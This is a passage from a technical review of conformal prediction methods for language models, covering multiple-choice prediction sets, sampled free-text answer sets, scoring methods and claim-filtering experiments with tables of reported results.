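The rank argument requires the scoring method to treat calibration answers and new answers alike. Suppose a user writes 20 prompts that ask a model to score claims, tries them all on the same 100 labelled answers, and keeps the one that deletes the fewest claims. A prompt can delete few claims because it scores them well or because the calibration answers happened to give it a lenient threshold. In the extreme case where all 20 prompts are equally good, their errors are independent, and the user always picks the one with the most lenient threshold, average coverage falls from 90% to about 84%. Real scoring prompts make similar errors, so the loss would usually be smaller, but the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

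Mohri and Hashimoto compared several claim scores on the answers they labelled, and the score based on agreement between repeated samples did particularly well. A user who chose that score because of this comparison would need new labelled answers to calibrate it. Learn-then-test can use the same answers to choose a setting and calibrate it if the settings are listed in advance, because it accounts for testing several of them.

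Cherian and colleagues used 1,421 health questions to learn the weights of their claim scores and the probability of correctness to guarantee for each prompt. They then calibrated on 2,354 other questions and tested on 500 more. With only 50 labelled answers, setting aside 20 for tuning leaves 30 for calibration, which raises the standard deviation of coverage at a 90% target from 4.1 to about 5.2 percentage points. If an existing score works reasonably well, it may be better to use it unchanged and calibrate on all 50.

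## Experiments with multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest test of conformal prediction on a language model. The possible answers are listed, exactly one is right, and grading only requires comparing a letter with the answer key. Ordinary conformal prediction therefore applies without sampled sets, claim splitting or a correctness judge.

### From option letters to a set

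The prompt lists the options and ends with words such as "The correct answer is:". The program then reads the model's raw scores z for the tokens A, B, C and D as the next token, ignores the rest of the vocabulary, and converts the four scores into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of A = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B) + e^(z_C) + e^(z_D))

As with the image classifier, an option's usual nonconformity score is one minus its probability. With a threshold of 0.85, two questions might give these results:

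| Question | A | B | C | D | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Frankenstein*? | Mary Shelley, 94% | Percy Shelley, 3% | Lord Byron, 2% | Bram Stoker, 1% | A |
| In which month of 1818 did it first appear? | January, 36% | March, 28% | June, 22% | October, 14% | A, B, C |

October has a score of 0.86 and just misses the threshold. Both sets contain the right answer, but the second leaves the reader to choose among three months.

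Some companies don't reveal their models' probabilities. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) instead asks the model the same question many times and measures uncertainty by how widely the answers spread around the most common one.

### Sixteen exam subjects

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, tested LLaMA-13B, a 2023 Meta model, on 16 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions with four options each. Because the wording of a prompt affects the probabilities, they asked each question with ten different prompts and averaged the results. They split each subject's questions in half at random 100 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other.

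Average coverage reached the 90% target in all 16 subjects. The average set ranged from 2.4 options in marketing to 3.7 in formal logic. Random sets averaging 3.6 of the four options would also give 90% coverage, so the sets for formal logic were valid but no better than guessing. With an 80% target, the average set fell to 3.2 options in formal logic, again the size that guessing would need, and to 1.6 in marketing.

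The model was right more often on questions with smaller prediction sets. In most subjects, when a set contained a single option, that option was right close to 90% of the time, well above the model's overall accuracy. Kumar and colleagues suggest using set size to decide which answers to send to a person for review.

They also calibrated on one subject and tested on another, which breaks exchangeability. With a threshold calibrated on high school computer science, coverage on business ethics was only about 83%. Business ethics was the harder subject and had larger prediction sets when calibrated on its own questions, so the computer science threshold was probably too strict for it. Coverage dropped less between similar subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

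The 83% figure needs some caution because the smallest subjects have only about 100 questions. With 100 questions each for calibration and testing, chance alone gives coverage a standard deviation of about four percentage points. The figure also comes from just one of 240 possible pairs of subjects. Still, the test shows that a threshold calibrated on one subject may not give the intended coverage on another, even when the question format stays the same. Some later methods try to correct this problem.

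### Ranking models by set size

In *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) ranked models by average set size as well as accuracy, because two models that choose the same answers can need sets of different sizes to reach 90% coverage. They prepared 10,000 questions for each of five tasks: exam knowledge, reading comprehension, common sense, choosing a reply in a dialogue and choosing a summary of a document. Every question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above", which were never correct. They used half of the questions for calibration, with a coverage target of 90%.

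The main comparison covered 11 open models with 6 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over the five tasks, the models' ranking by accuracy was almost the same as their ranking by set size. The six most accurate models also had the six smallest average sets, in the same order. The only notable difference was that InternLM-7B ranked seventh by accuracy but ninth by set size.

Ye and colleagues point out four pairs of models in which the much more accurate model had larger sets on a particular task. These cases depend heavily on the choice of nonconformity score, because the reported set sizes are averages over two scores. The simple score is one minus the option's probability. The other score, APS, is the sum of the probabilities of all options from the most likely down to the one being scored. For the question about the month in which *Frankenstein* appeared, the four options have APS scores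 of 0.36, 0.64, 0.86 and 1.00.

On the common-sense task, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an event, the two scores gave these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Average set, simple score | Coverage, simple score | Average set, APS | Coverage, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 91.0% | 1.01 | 91% | 3.03 | 99% |
| Yi-6B | 76.5% | 1.53 | 90% | 2.22 | 95% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.9% | 2.36 | 90% | 2.59 | 90% |
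| InternLM-7B | 46.2% | 3.17 | 90% | 3.39 | 90% |
| MPT-7B | 25.5% | 3.60 | 90% | 3.60 | 90% |

Qwen-14B had the smallest sets with the simple score but larger sets than Yi-6B with APS, where its coverage was 99%, far above the target. The likely reason is that the benchmark adds the model's most probable option to any empty set. If the APS threshold is 0.98 and the model gives one option a probability of 99%, that option's score exceeds the threshold and the set is empty. The option added back is usually right, but calibration had counted such cases as misses. This made the threshold looser than necessary and let extra options into Qwen-14B's other sets, so comparing its set sizes with those of a model at 90% coverage is unfair.

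With the simple score alone, the more accurate model has the smaller sets in three of the four pairs. In the fourth pair, InternLM-7B and Falcon-7B on summaries, it also does once the two options that were never right are removed. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that more accurate models are often more uncertain.

Set size also stops being a useful measure once a model is accurate enough. Qwen-14B answered 91.5% of the reading questions correctly, so its top answer alone met the 90% target, and its sets averaged 1.00 options with the simple score. For stronger models, a benchmark would need a lower error level, such as 1%, to show differences in set size.

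Set size carries information about individual questions, but the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to each set size separately. When InternLM-7B answered exam questions, single-option sets were right only 80% of the time with the simple score, compared with 93% with APS. Someone who acts only on single-option sets should check how often those sets are right, because the marginal guarantee is an average over sets of all sizes.

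Ye and colleagues also estimated probabilities for OpenAI's closed models by drawing 50 answers to each MMLU question. GPT-4, from 2023, was right 82% of the time and its sets averaged 1.65 options, compared with 63% and 3.05 for the older GPT-3.5. To check the method, they applied it to Qwen-72B, whose probabilities are available. Sampling gave sets averaging 2.43 options with 90.5% coverage, while the model's actual probabilities gave slightly smaller sets, averaging 2.33 options, with higher coverage. *Uncertainty aware LLM*, a review of over 106 studies, reports that, by contrast, methods that don't use the model's raw scores tended to have smaller sets and come closer to their coverage targets. This comparison may partly reflect differences in the studies' models and tasks.

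### Rating political claims

*Conformal Prediction for Complex Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* (Nechita, 2026) reports a more practical test, with fact-checking as a multiple-choice question. It uses more than 10,000 claims that the website PolitiFact checked between 2007 and January 2026. The options are the site's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Nechita compared three nonconformity scores on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with a 90% coverage target.

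When the prompt included PolitiFact's article about the claim, the sets were small enough to be useful to a human fact-checker. Without the article, they typically contained both true and false ratings, so a set could meet its coverage target without indicating whether the claim was true.

The first condition is much easier than checking a new claim, because the article contains the evidence and reasoning behind the rating. The model mainly has to recognise a conclusion that a journalist has already reached. The second condition is closer to a fact-checker's starting point, although a real system could search for other evidence.

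### Asking again with fewer options

A set can also be an intermediate step towards a single answer. *Prune 'n Predict* (Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues, 2025) removes the options outside the set and asks the model again. If the set for a four-option question is {C, D}, the method deletes A and B, relabels the remaining options as A and B, and repeats the question. It keeps the original answer if the set is empty, has one option or contains every option.

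Deleting wrong options makes the question easier, but deleting the right one makes a correct answer impossible. For questions with k options left, the new accuracy is

P(right option is left) × P(model picks it | right option is left).

They tested three small open models on MMLU, on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and on ToolAlpaca (choosing the right software tool for a task). Each dataset came in versions with four, 10 and 15 options, making 27 combinations. The coverage target was 95%. The table shows a selection of the results, including those for learned scores, where a small neural network, trained to make the sets small, replaces the model's own probabilities:

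| Dataset and model | Options | Original accuracy | After asking again | After asking again, learned scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Phi-3 | 4 | 70.3% | 69.1% | 69.3% |
| MMLU, Phi-3 | 15 | 53.5% | 58.1% | 58.2% |
| ToolAlpaca, Llama-3 | 15 | 81.4% | 87.9% | 88.7% |
| TruthfulQA, Phi-3 | 15 | 46.8% | 46.3% | 51.4% |

With the model's own probabilities, the largest gain was 6.4 percentage points, and the gains were statistically significant in nine of the 27 combinations. With learned scores, the largest gain was 7.2 points, and the gains were significant in 13 of the 27. None of the losses were significant with either method. With four options, only one of the 18 comparisons showed a significant gain.

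For Phi-3 on MMLU, the effect of pruning depended on the number of options. With 15 options, accuracy on questions that had five left after pruning rose from 53% to 64%. With four options, accuracy on questions that had two left fell from 70% to 67%. Pruning kept the right option in 91.5% of these two-option questions, and the model then picked it 73% of the time, which gives an accuracy of 0.915 × 0.73, or about 67%. Having fewer wrong options to choose from did not help the model enough to make up for the right options lost.

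Choosing the error level involves the same trade-off. Vishwakarma and colleagues tried values from 1% to 50%. Accuracy rose and then fell as the error level increased, because the method deleted almost nothing at very low levels and too many right answers at high ones. The 95% guarantee covers only the set, not the final answer, which was wrong almost half the time in some of these tests.

The first round of pruning can use a different model. One experiment used a cheap score based on embeddings to choose which tables to show GPT-4 when it wrote database queries. Over 200 queries, this reduced the average number of tables from 7.3 to 2.7 and the cost by 45%. Accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 32.0% when GPT-4 was shown every table, a difference of one query.

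### What carries over to open text

Some difficulties in these experiments come from the multiple-choice format. *Set-LLM* (2025) points out that reordering the options can change a model's answer, and proposes a model whose output does not depend on their order. Free-text questions have no options to reorder, so they do not have this problem.

Prediction sets remain sensitive to wording. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns that two questions with the same meaning can yield different sets even if marginal coverage holds. The benchmark by Ye and colleagues includes a question about the causes of muscle fatigue whose right answer was A. With APS, three ways of prompting the same model gave {A, B, D}, {A, F} and {A, E}, while the simple score gave {A} each time. All these sets contain the right answer, but a reader would draw different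 conclusions from them.

Choosing an answer is also a different skill from writing one. A model might reject three bad summaries in a multiple-choice question without being able to write a good one. The benchmark's summary task asked models to select a good summary, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this format mainly tests understanding.

The greatest difference is that a multiple-choice question supplies the right answer. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) samples responses for both kinds of question, matching them to options in one case and grouping them by meaning in the other. If the model never samples the right option on a multiple-choice question, the program can still give that option a small probability and include it in the set. In open text, there is nothing to include. *MiRD* (2026) makes this explicit by splitting the probability of a miss into two parts:

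P(miss) = P(no right sample) + P(miss | some right sample) × P(some right sample)

With listed options, the first part is zero, whereas in open text it is the minimum miss rate discussed earlier.

Ye and colleagues measured the effect by sampling 20 free-text answers to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. None of the seven models reached 90% coverage. Qwen-72B came closest at 89%, with an average of 2.6 answers per set, while Falcon-7B reached only 77% with an average of 6.3. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer, so some sets counted as misses may have contained correct answers in different words.

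## Experiments with sampled sets and different scores

The conformal guarantee holds for any nonconformity score that the user fixes before calibration, provided that sampling produces a correct answer often enough. Coverage close to the target is therefore weak evidence that a score is good. A better score gives smaller sets, requires fewer samples from the model, and produces fewer uninformative sets.

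*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* tested this on six collections of questions, sampling 20 answers per question from each of five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its score combines the model's token probabilities, the similarity between the sampled answers, and the number of answers that share a meaning. Removing components of the score barely changed coverage but noticeably changed set size.

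### How to score a free-text answer

Sequence likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. The product shrinks with length, so ten tokens at 90% each have a likelihood of 35%, and 100 such tokens have 0.003%. Quach and colleagues soften this effect by using

quality = likelihood^(1/c), with c = ((5 + L)/6)^0.6,

where L is the length of the answer in tokens. This raises the two figures to 54% and 15%. Long answers still score lower, and the user needs access to the token probabilities.

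Scoring by sampling frequency requires only the model's text output. A program groups the sampled answers by meaning and scores each one by its group's share of the samples. Differences in wording don't affect the score, but the estimate is coarse. With ten samples, the share moves in steps of ten percentage points. If an answer's true probability under the model is 30%, its observed share has a standard deviation of about 14 points.

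Some methods add semantic similarity, so that an answer also gets credit for being close in meaning to other common answers. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, combine it with frequency in a method called LofreeCP. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, use the nonconformity score

1 − ½F − ½ × (sum over groups of S_k × F_k) / K,

where F is the share of the answer's own group, F_k is the share of group k, S_k is the similarity between the answer and that group, and K is the number of groups. If all the samples agree, the score is zero. If every sample is different, all the answers have almost the same high score.

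Two other scores are based on entropy. Predictive entropy averages the negative log-likelihood of the sampled answers, while semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning. Both give one number per prompt, so they can help a system decide when to abstain but can't separate right answers from wrong ones in the same set.

### One prompt under two scores

Suppose a model answers "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" ten times, as in the table below. The likelihood score is one minus the probability of the exact wording. For the ConU score, suppose "Mary Shelley" and "Percy Shelley" have a similarity of 0.6 and all other pairs of groups have a similarity of 0.2.

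| Answer | Times sampled | Probability of wording | Likelihood score | ConU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Shelley | 2 | 22% | 0.78 | 0.825 |
| Mary Shelley | 2 | 18% | 0.82 | 0.605 |
| Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley | 2 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.605 |
| It was Mary Shelley | 1 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.605 |
| Lord Byron | 1 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.915 |
| Mary Shelley, in 1818 | 1 | 8% | 0.92 | 0.605 |
| Bram Stoker | 1 | 6% | 0.94 | 0.915 |

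The four wordings of "Mary Shelley" form one group with a share of 0.6. The similarity term is (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1)/4, or 0.19, so the ConU score is 1 − 0.3 − 0.095 = 0.605.

The likelihood score ranks Percy Shelley first because the model divides its probability for the right answer among four wordings. Any threshold that admits Mary Shelley also admits Percy. With ConU, any threshold from 0.605 up to 0.825 returns Mary Shelley alone. But similarity can also favour a wrong answer. Percy's score would be 0.855 instead of 0.825 if his name were no closer to Mary's than Lord Byron's is.

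### X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia

Quach and colleagues compared the stopping rules described earlier. Their baseline counts the draws and rejects nothing. Of the two likelihood-based versions, one uses the highest quality score in the set and the other uses the sum of the scores. Both apply the rejection rules.

A small model trained on chest X-rays wrote the X-ray reports, a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 wrote the news summaries, and LLaMA-13B answered questions from TriviaQA. Quach and colleagues used fixed rules to mark each output right or wrong by comparing it with a human reference. They usually drew at most 20 samples per prompt. They repeated each experiment 100 times, using 30% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing.

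No version's average miss rate exceeded the target. On TriviaQA, both likelihood-based versions gave sets less than half the size of the baseline's, averaged over the achievable error levels. On X-ray reports and news summaries, the baseline's sets were comparable in size to theirs.

Likelihood may explain only part of the reduction in set size on TriviaQA. Another version in the same tests, which counted draws but rejected duplicates, produced sets about as small as the likelihood-based versions did. Trivia answers are short, so 20 samples often include exact duplicates, whereas two X-ray reports are rarely identical. This would explain why the gain was smaller on long texts.

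The likelihood scores had a clearer advantage in the number of samples drawn. Stopping once the best score was high enough led to far fewer extra samples after the first acceptable answer than counting did, and fewer than using the sum of the scores. In one example with the sum, sampling stopped at the ninth news summary because the scores added up to more than 1.02, although the ninth summary was not the best.

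Likelihood also seems to have been a poor guide to summary quality. In the run that produced this example, calibration set the quality threshold so low that it rejected nothing, and only the duplicate rule removed summaries. Quach and colleagues show a case where the model gave one summary a high score even though the sampled summaries left out some of the main ideas.

### ConU on seven models

Wang, Duan and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and used a 90% coverage target. They tested seven models from 2024 or earlier on four collections of questions, including MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with the options removed. These are some of the results:

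| Model | TriviaQA: coverage | Average set | MedQA: coverage | Average set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 91% | 2.28 | 100% | 4.28 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 94% | 2.34 | 90% | 2.68 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 93% | 1.96 | 92% | 2.49 |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | 92% | 1.03 | 94% | 2.15 |

The guarantee for these seemingly small sets assumes that at least one of the ten answers is right. If that holds for 80% of questions, 90% coverage on those questions means only 72% coverage overall. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's most likely answer was right on 38% of the MedQA questions, so 100% coverage would be remarkable if the test included questions with no right sample.

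The 100% figure may also be due to ties between scores. With ten samples, many right answers occur only once and have nearly the same score. A threshold at that score also admits most other rare answers, which raises both coverage and set size.

Wang, Duan and colleagues also picked the answer with the lowest ConU score from each set. In the cases they report, this was 0.4 to 5.3 percentage points more accurate than using the model's most likely answer. The conformal threshold can't have caused this gain, because the lowest-scoring answer in a set is also the lowest-scoring of all ten samples. The threshold affects the choice only when it leaves the set empty.

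### How often a set needs "everything else"

Noorani and colleagues compared how often their missing-mass method, conformal language modeling and SCOPE-Gen need the label "everything else". They had to adapt the two earlier methods, which had no such label.

Noorani and colleagues kept each earlier method's original procedure and added the label to its possible outputs, where it counted as coverage. The earlier methods also have no setting for the average number of draws, so the researchers measured how many draws those methods used and gave their own method a matching budget. In further tests at other coverage targets, they gave it the smaller of the two earlier methods' budgets.

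The tasks were 300 maths problems from GSM8K, answered by Mixtral-8x7B, and 250 questions each about dates and geometric shapes, answered by LLaMA-3-8B. Half of the prompts were for calibration and half for testing, and the results are averages over 50 random splits. The table gives the share of sets that included the label:

| Task | Coverage target | Conformal language modeling | SCOPE-Gen | Missing-mass method |
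|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 90% | 54% | 10% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| GSM8K | 97% | 74% | 56% | 48% |
| Shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| Shapes | 90% | 77% | 93% | 76% |
| Dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |
| Dates | 90% | 63% | 92% | 72% |

At 95% coverage on GSM8K, the missing-mass method needed the label in 16% of sets, compared with 70% and 61% for the other two methods. This gap depends heavily on the target coverage. At 97%, the missing-mass method needed the label in 48% of sets, and at 80%, SCOPE-Gen never needed it. The 16% figure had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across the splits.

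On the date questions with a 90% target, conformal language modeling used the label less often than the missing-mass method, but its coverage was only 84%. Its coverage also fell short in several other tests. This is odd, because its two-level guarantee normally pushes average coverage above the target. Adding the label may have interfered with its calibration, which would make the comparison less informative. The earlier methods were also designed to return null when a target is out of reach, not to use the label sparingly.

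Noorani and colleagues tested the two parts of their method separately against a baseline that draws the same number of answers for every prompt. Adapting the number of draws to the prompt helped most when the budget was small, because with a large budget the baseline already found most of the right answers it would ever find. Their conformal score reduced the use of the label at every budget they tried.

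### Do scores need the model's probabilities?

As mentioned earlier, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo's review, *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, found that text-only methods worked better than scores that use token probabilities, and the difference was larger for open-ended answers. They had expected the opposite, because a model's token probabilities contain information that its text doesn't show. They suggest that agreement between samples may track correctness more directly than token probabilities, which are often poorly calibrated.

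Su and colleagues also report that LofreeCP mostly outperformed methods that use probabilities, on questions with and without listed options.

Wang, Duan and colleagues compared scores on the same answers, though they measured something other than set size. They asked how well each score separates questions that the model answered correctly from those it got wrong. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows averages over five open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters:

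| Score | Uses token probabilities | TriviaQA | Conversational questions | MedQA | Medical entrance exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | Yes | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy | Yes | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Entropy weighted by each token's relevance | Yes | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Similarity between samples | No | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| ConU | No | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

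Predictive entropy was no better than chance on the medical questions. But weighting the tokens by relevance closed most of the gap to the text-only scores, so how a score uses the probabilities seems to matter as much as whether it uses them. ConU was only slightly better than a simpler similarity measure, and slightly worse on the conversational questions.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *COPU*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their method feeds each candidate answer back to the model along with the question, multiplies the token probabilities, and rescales the products so that they add up to one across the candidates. They compared it with other methods on TriviaQA, using Llama-2-7B:

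| Method | Uses token probabilities | Coverage, 75% target | Average set | Coverage, 68% target | Average set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First few answers | Yes | 77% | 5.32 | 71% | 2.00 |
| Conformal language modeling | Yes | 76% | 2.26 | 69% | 1.30 |
| LofreeCP | No | 65% | 3.14 | 65% | 3.11 |
| COPU | Yes | 74% | 1.47 | 68% | 1.12 |

LofreeCP had larger sets than COPU and missed both targets. Its coverage stayed between 64% and 65% at all eight targets tested, and its set size barely changed. Calibration should respond to the target, so this pattern suggests a limit in the sampling or the implementation, not just a weak score.

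COPU also had an advantage it would not have in real use, where no reference answer is available. Wang, Jiang and colleagues added the reference answer to the candidates whenever the model had not sampled it, for test questions as well as calibration questions. COPU could therefore cover answers that the model never produced, while the other methods could cover only answers that it had sampled.

Adding the reference answer to the samples also undermines their finding that five samples per question are enough. Coverage stayed near 90% when they varied the number of samples, but the main reason to draw more is to find a correct answer, and the reference answer already supplies one. Without it, the number of samples would limit coverage, as it does for other sampled sets.

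None of these experiments settles which kind of score gives smaller sets. A fair test would use the same sampled answers, grouping by meaning and calibration questions for both kinds, and count a question as a miss when no sampled answer is right. The evidence favours text-only scores for detecting wrong answers, at least with models of this size and age.

### What the average set size hides

Wang, Jiang and colleagues treat a small average set as a sign of a confident model. With a 90% target on TriviaQA, their sets averaged 1.02 answers for Falcon-7B and 1.98 for the newer Llama-3-8B. In Ye and colleagues' free-text experiment, Falcon-7B's sets averaged 6.3 answers and still missed the 90% target. The added reference answers probably explain much of this difference. COPU also makes no adjustment for length, so a short reference answer may have scored better than the model's longer answers.

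Empty sets also lower the average set size. Wang, Duan and colleagues report that ConU sometimes rejects all ten samples. If 10% of sets are empty and the rest average 2.5 answers, the overall average is 2.25. The empty sets may still be useful as abstentions. With LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on MedQA at the 90% target, almost every non-empty set contained a right answer. But a reader would want to know how often the system returns nothing, which the average doesn't show.

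The "everything else" label can distort the average set size in the same way. Noorani and colleagues explain that when their method has to include the label in a set, it removes sampled answers, since the label already guarantees coverage. Suppose one system returns two answers to every prompt, while another returns one answer to 80% of prompts and only the label to the rest. The second system has a smaller average set size but gives no usable answer to 20% of prompts. Noorani and colleagues therefore report the share of sets with the label separately, and argue that a larger set without the label is more informative than a smaller set with it.

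Repeated answers, by contrast, make sets look less certain than they are. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* merged answers with a sentence similarity above 0.9, which consistently made the sets smaller. But merging answers that look alike, like the duplicate rule of Quach and colleagues, can hide a disagreement that the reader needs to see.

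## Experiments with claim filters and how much text survives

A claim filter can meet its target by deleting text, so the most important measure is how much useful text survives. In some experiments, filtering left shorter but still usable biographies, while in others it left nine in ten questions with no answer.

### GPT-4 on biographies, searches and mathematics

Mohri and Hashimoto took the first 50 prompts from each of three benchmarks: FActScore, which asks for short biographies, Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches, and MATH. GPT-4 answered from memory in the winter of 2023–24. Their best claim score gave roughly these results:

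| Benchmark | Answers with no false claims, unfiltered | Filtered | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | Half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

Deleting more claims raised the MATH figure to 95%, and the filter still kept most of them. Biographies lost the most text because about three in four contained a false claim before filtering.

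The best score was agreement with five additional answers, with GPT-4's stated confidence breaking ties. Stated confidence alone also gave a reasonable trade-off. Mohri and Hashimoto compared these two scores with random scores and with one that rated earlier claims higher. They also included an oracle based on the human verdicts to show the best result any score could achieve.

At the 80% target, most biographies lost about half of their claims, so the average reflects a typical biography rather than a mix of untouched and empty ones. When GPT-4 listed four people called John Estes, the filter kept only the blues guitarist. For a Colombian high jumper, it left only advice to use a search engine. In a MATH problem, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1, and gave the middle term as i instead of −i. The filter removed that step and the wrong total, so the reader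 still had to work out the middle term.

### What ordinary factuality hides

Because ordinary factuality counts an empty output as a success, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, propose four further measures. Suppose a filter processes 100 answers, of which 80 originally contained enough information to answer the prompt:

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
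|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factuality | Outputs with no false claims, including empty ones | 90 of 100 |
| Non-empty rate | Outputs that keep at least one claim | 60 of 100 |
| Non-vacuous factuality | Non-empty outputs with no false claims | 50 of 60 |
| Sufficient correctness | Outputs with enough correct information to answer the prompt | 36 of 100 |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | The same outputs, as a share of the answers that were sufficient before filtering | 36 of 80 |

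The last two measures detect a loss that the non-empty rate misses. If the question is when *Frankenstein* first appeared and the filter leaves only "Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*", the output is non-empty and true but doesn't answer the question.

Conditional sufficient correctness separates damage done by the filter from weaknesses in the original answer. Chen and colleagues report that it always matched or exceeded sufficient correctness, as it must, because their formula divides the same number of outputs by a smaller total. The gap was wider for mathematics and search questions than for biographies, which means that more of the original answers to those questions were insufficient before filtering.

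### The price of a 95% target

At high targets, Chen and colleagues found that every scoring method kept only a limited share of the true claims. Rehman and Yeh measured the non-empty rate and non-vacuous factuality for GPT-4o-mini, and the follow-up, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, did so for GPT-6 Luna. Both studies used systems that look up documents before answering. HotpotQA, one of their benchmarks, has questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. An answer was fully supported if the judge marked every remaining claim as supported:

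| Model | Benchmark | Non-empty, 90% target | Share of these fully supported | Non-empty, 95% target | Share of these fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 80% | 89% | 36% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 51% | 85% | 17% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 74% | 89% | 51% | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 52% | 84% | 11% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions | 32% | 74% | 10% | 72% |
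| GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 78% | 90% | 48% | 95% |

At the 95% target, the filter kept between 11% and 43% of GPT-6 Luna's claims and between 4% and 31% of GPT-4o-mini's.

Without a filter, 65% of GPT-6 Luna's answers to Natural Questions were fully supported. A system that returned a random 14% of these answers unedited and withheld the rest would give an unsupported claim on only about 5% of questions (0.14 × 35%). It would meet the 95% target without being able to detect errors. Of the answers the filter let through, 89% were fully supported, compared with an expected 65% under random selection.

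For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, it is less clear that the filter did better than withholding answers at random. Raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the non-empty rate from 65% to 10%, but the share of non-empty answers that were fully supported rose only from 70% to 72%. The 72% is an average over 100 random splits with about three non-empty answers each. Pooling the splits gives about 63%, since 9.7% of all outputs were non-empty and 3.6% of all outputs failed. Unfiltered answers were fully supported 56% to 76% of the time across the study's six combinations of model and benchmark.

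The claim score is a likely cause. It is high when a claim resembles a document relevant to the search, but a false claim about the right subject can resemble that document as closely as a true one.

The small calibration sets also made the 95% results worse. Each had only 30 answers, so a single confident error could set the threshold.

### Whether better scores save more text

A filter can delete true claims even when its score ranks an answer's claims correctly, because all answers share one threshold. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters descriptions of images, gives the example of a photograph of a pizza. Two false claims about it scored 0.385 and 0.696, and a true claim about a wine glass scored 0.927. The threshold was 0.940, so the filter deleted all three.

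Chen and colleagues tested whether larger language models are better at scoring claims. In their main comparison, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, wrote the answers using a reference text, and open models scored the claims. Among Llama models, scoring improved as size increased from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, sometimes did better than much larger Qwen3 models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did not consistently beat gpt-oss-20b.

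Prompting the scorer for a number worked better than prompting it for yes or no, probably because yes-or-no scores allow few possible threshold levels. Averaging several responses and showing the scorer the reference text also helped. Asking it to reason step by step or highlight evidence did not reliably help.

They then compared these scorers with entailment models, which are trained to decide whether one text supports another. On biographies, a 184-million-parameter model that compared each claim with the whole reference text matched or beat the language models. On MATH, the language models kept more true claims and left fewer outputs empty, with similar factuality.

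Chen and colleagues report that the small entailment model uses over 100 times less computation than the larger scorer. For a single call of 2,000 tokens, their estimates show gpt-oss-20b using about 29 times as much computation as the entailment model. Averaging five language-model responses per claim would raise this ratio to about 147, so the difference depends on how many responses the user averages.

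The result also depends on a good reference text. Chen and colleagues assumed that the system always retrieves enough material to answer the question, and an entailment model can't score a claim without such material. For MATH, GPT-5-nano wrote background knowledge to serve as the reference, which may not have covered the particular calculations in a solution. Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score needs no reference, but it requires five more answers from the model.

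### Keeping dependent steps together

Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested their graph-based filter on GPT-4 solutions from Mohri and Hashimoto's set of MATH problems. They measured coherent factuality, a stricter standard that also requires each step to follow from earlier ones. The filter kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% coherent factuality, and nearly 90% of the claims at 85%. The ordinary claim filter missed its targets under this standard.

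The best score tested for strict targets averaged a step's own risk with the median risk of the steps that depend on it. With this score, the filter kept at least 40% of the claims even at the highest targets. For most targets, the filter kept fewer claims when a simple chain, in which every step depends on all the earlier ones, replaced the graph.

They also returned the filtered solutions to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. This table shows the error rates of the completed solutions:

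| Error level of the filter | Original solutions | Completed from ordinary filter | Completed from graph-based filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28% | 26% | 10% |
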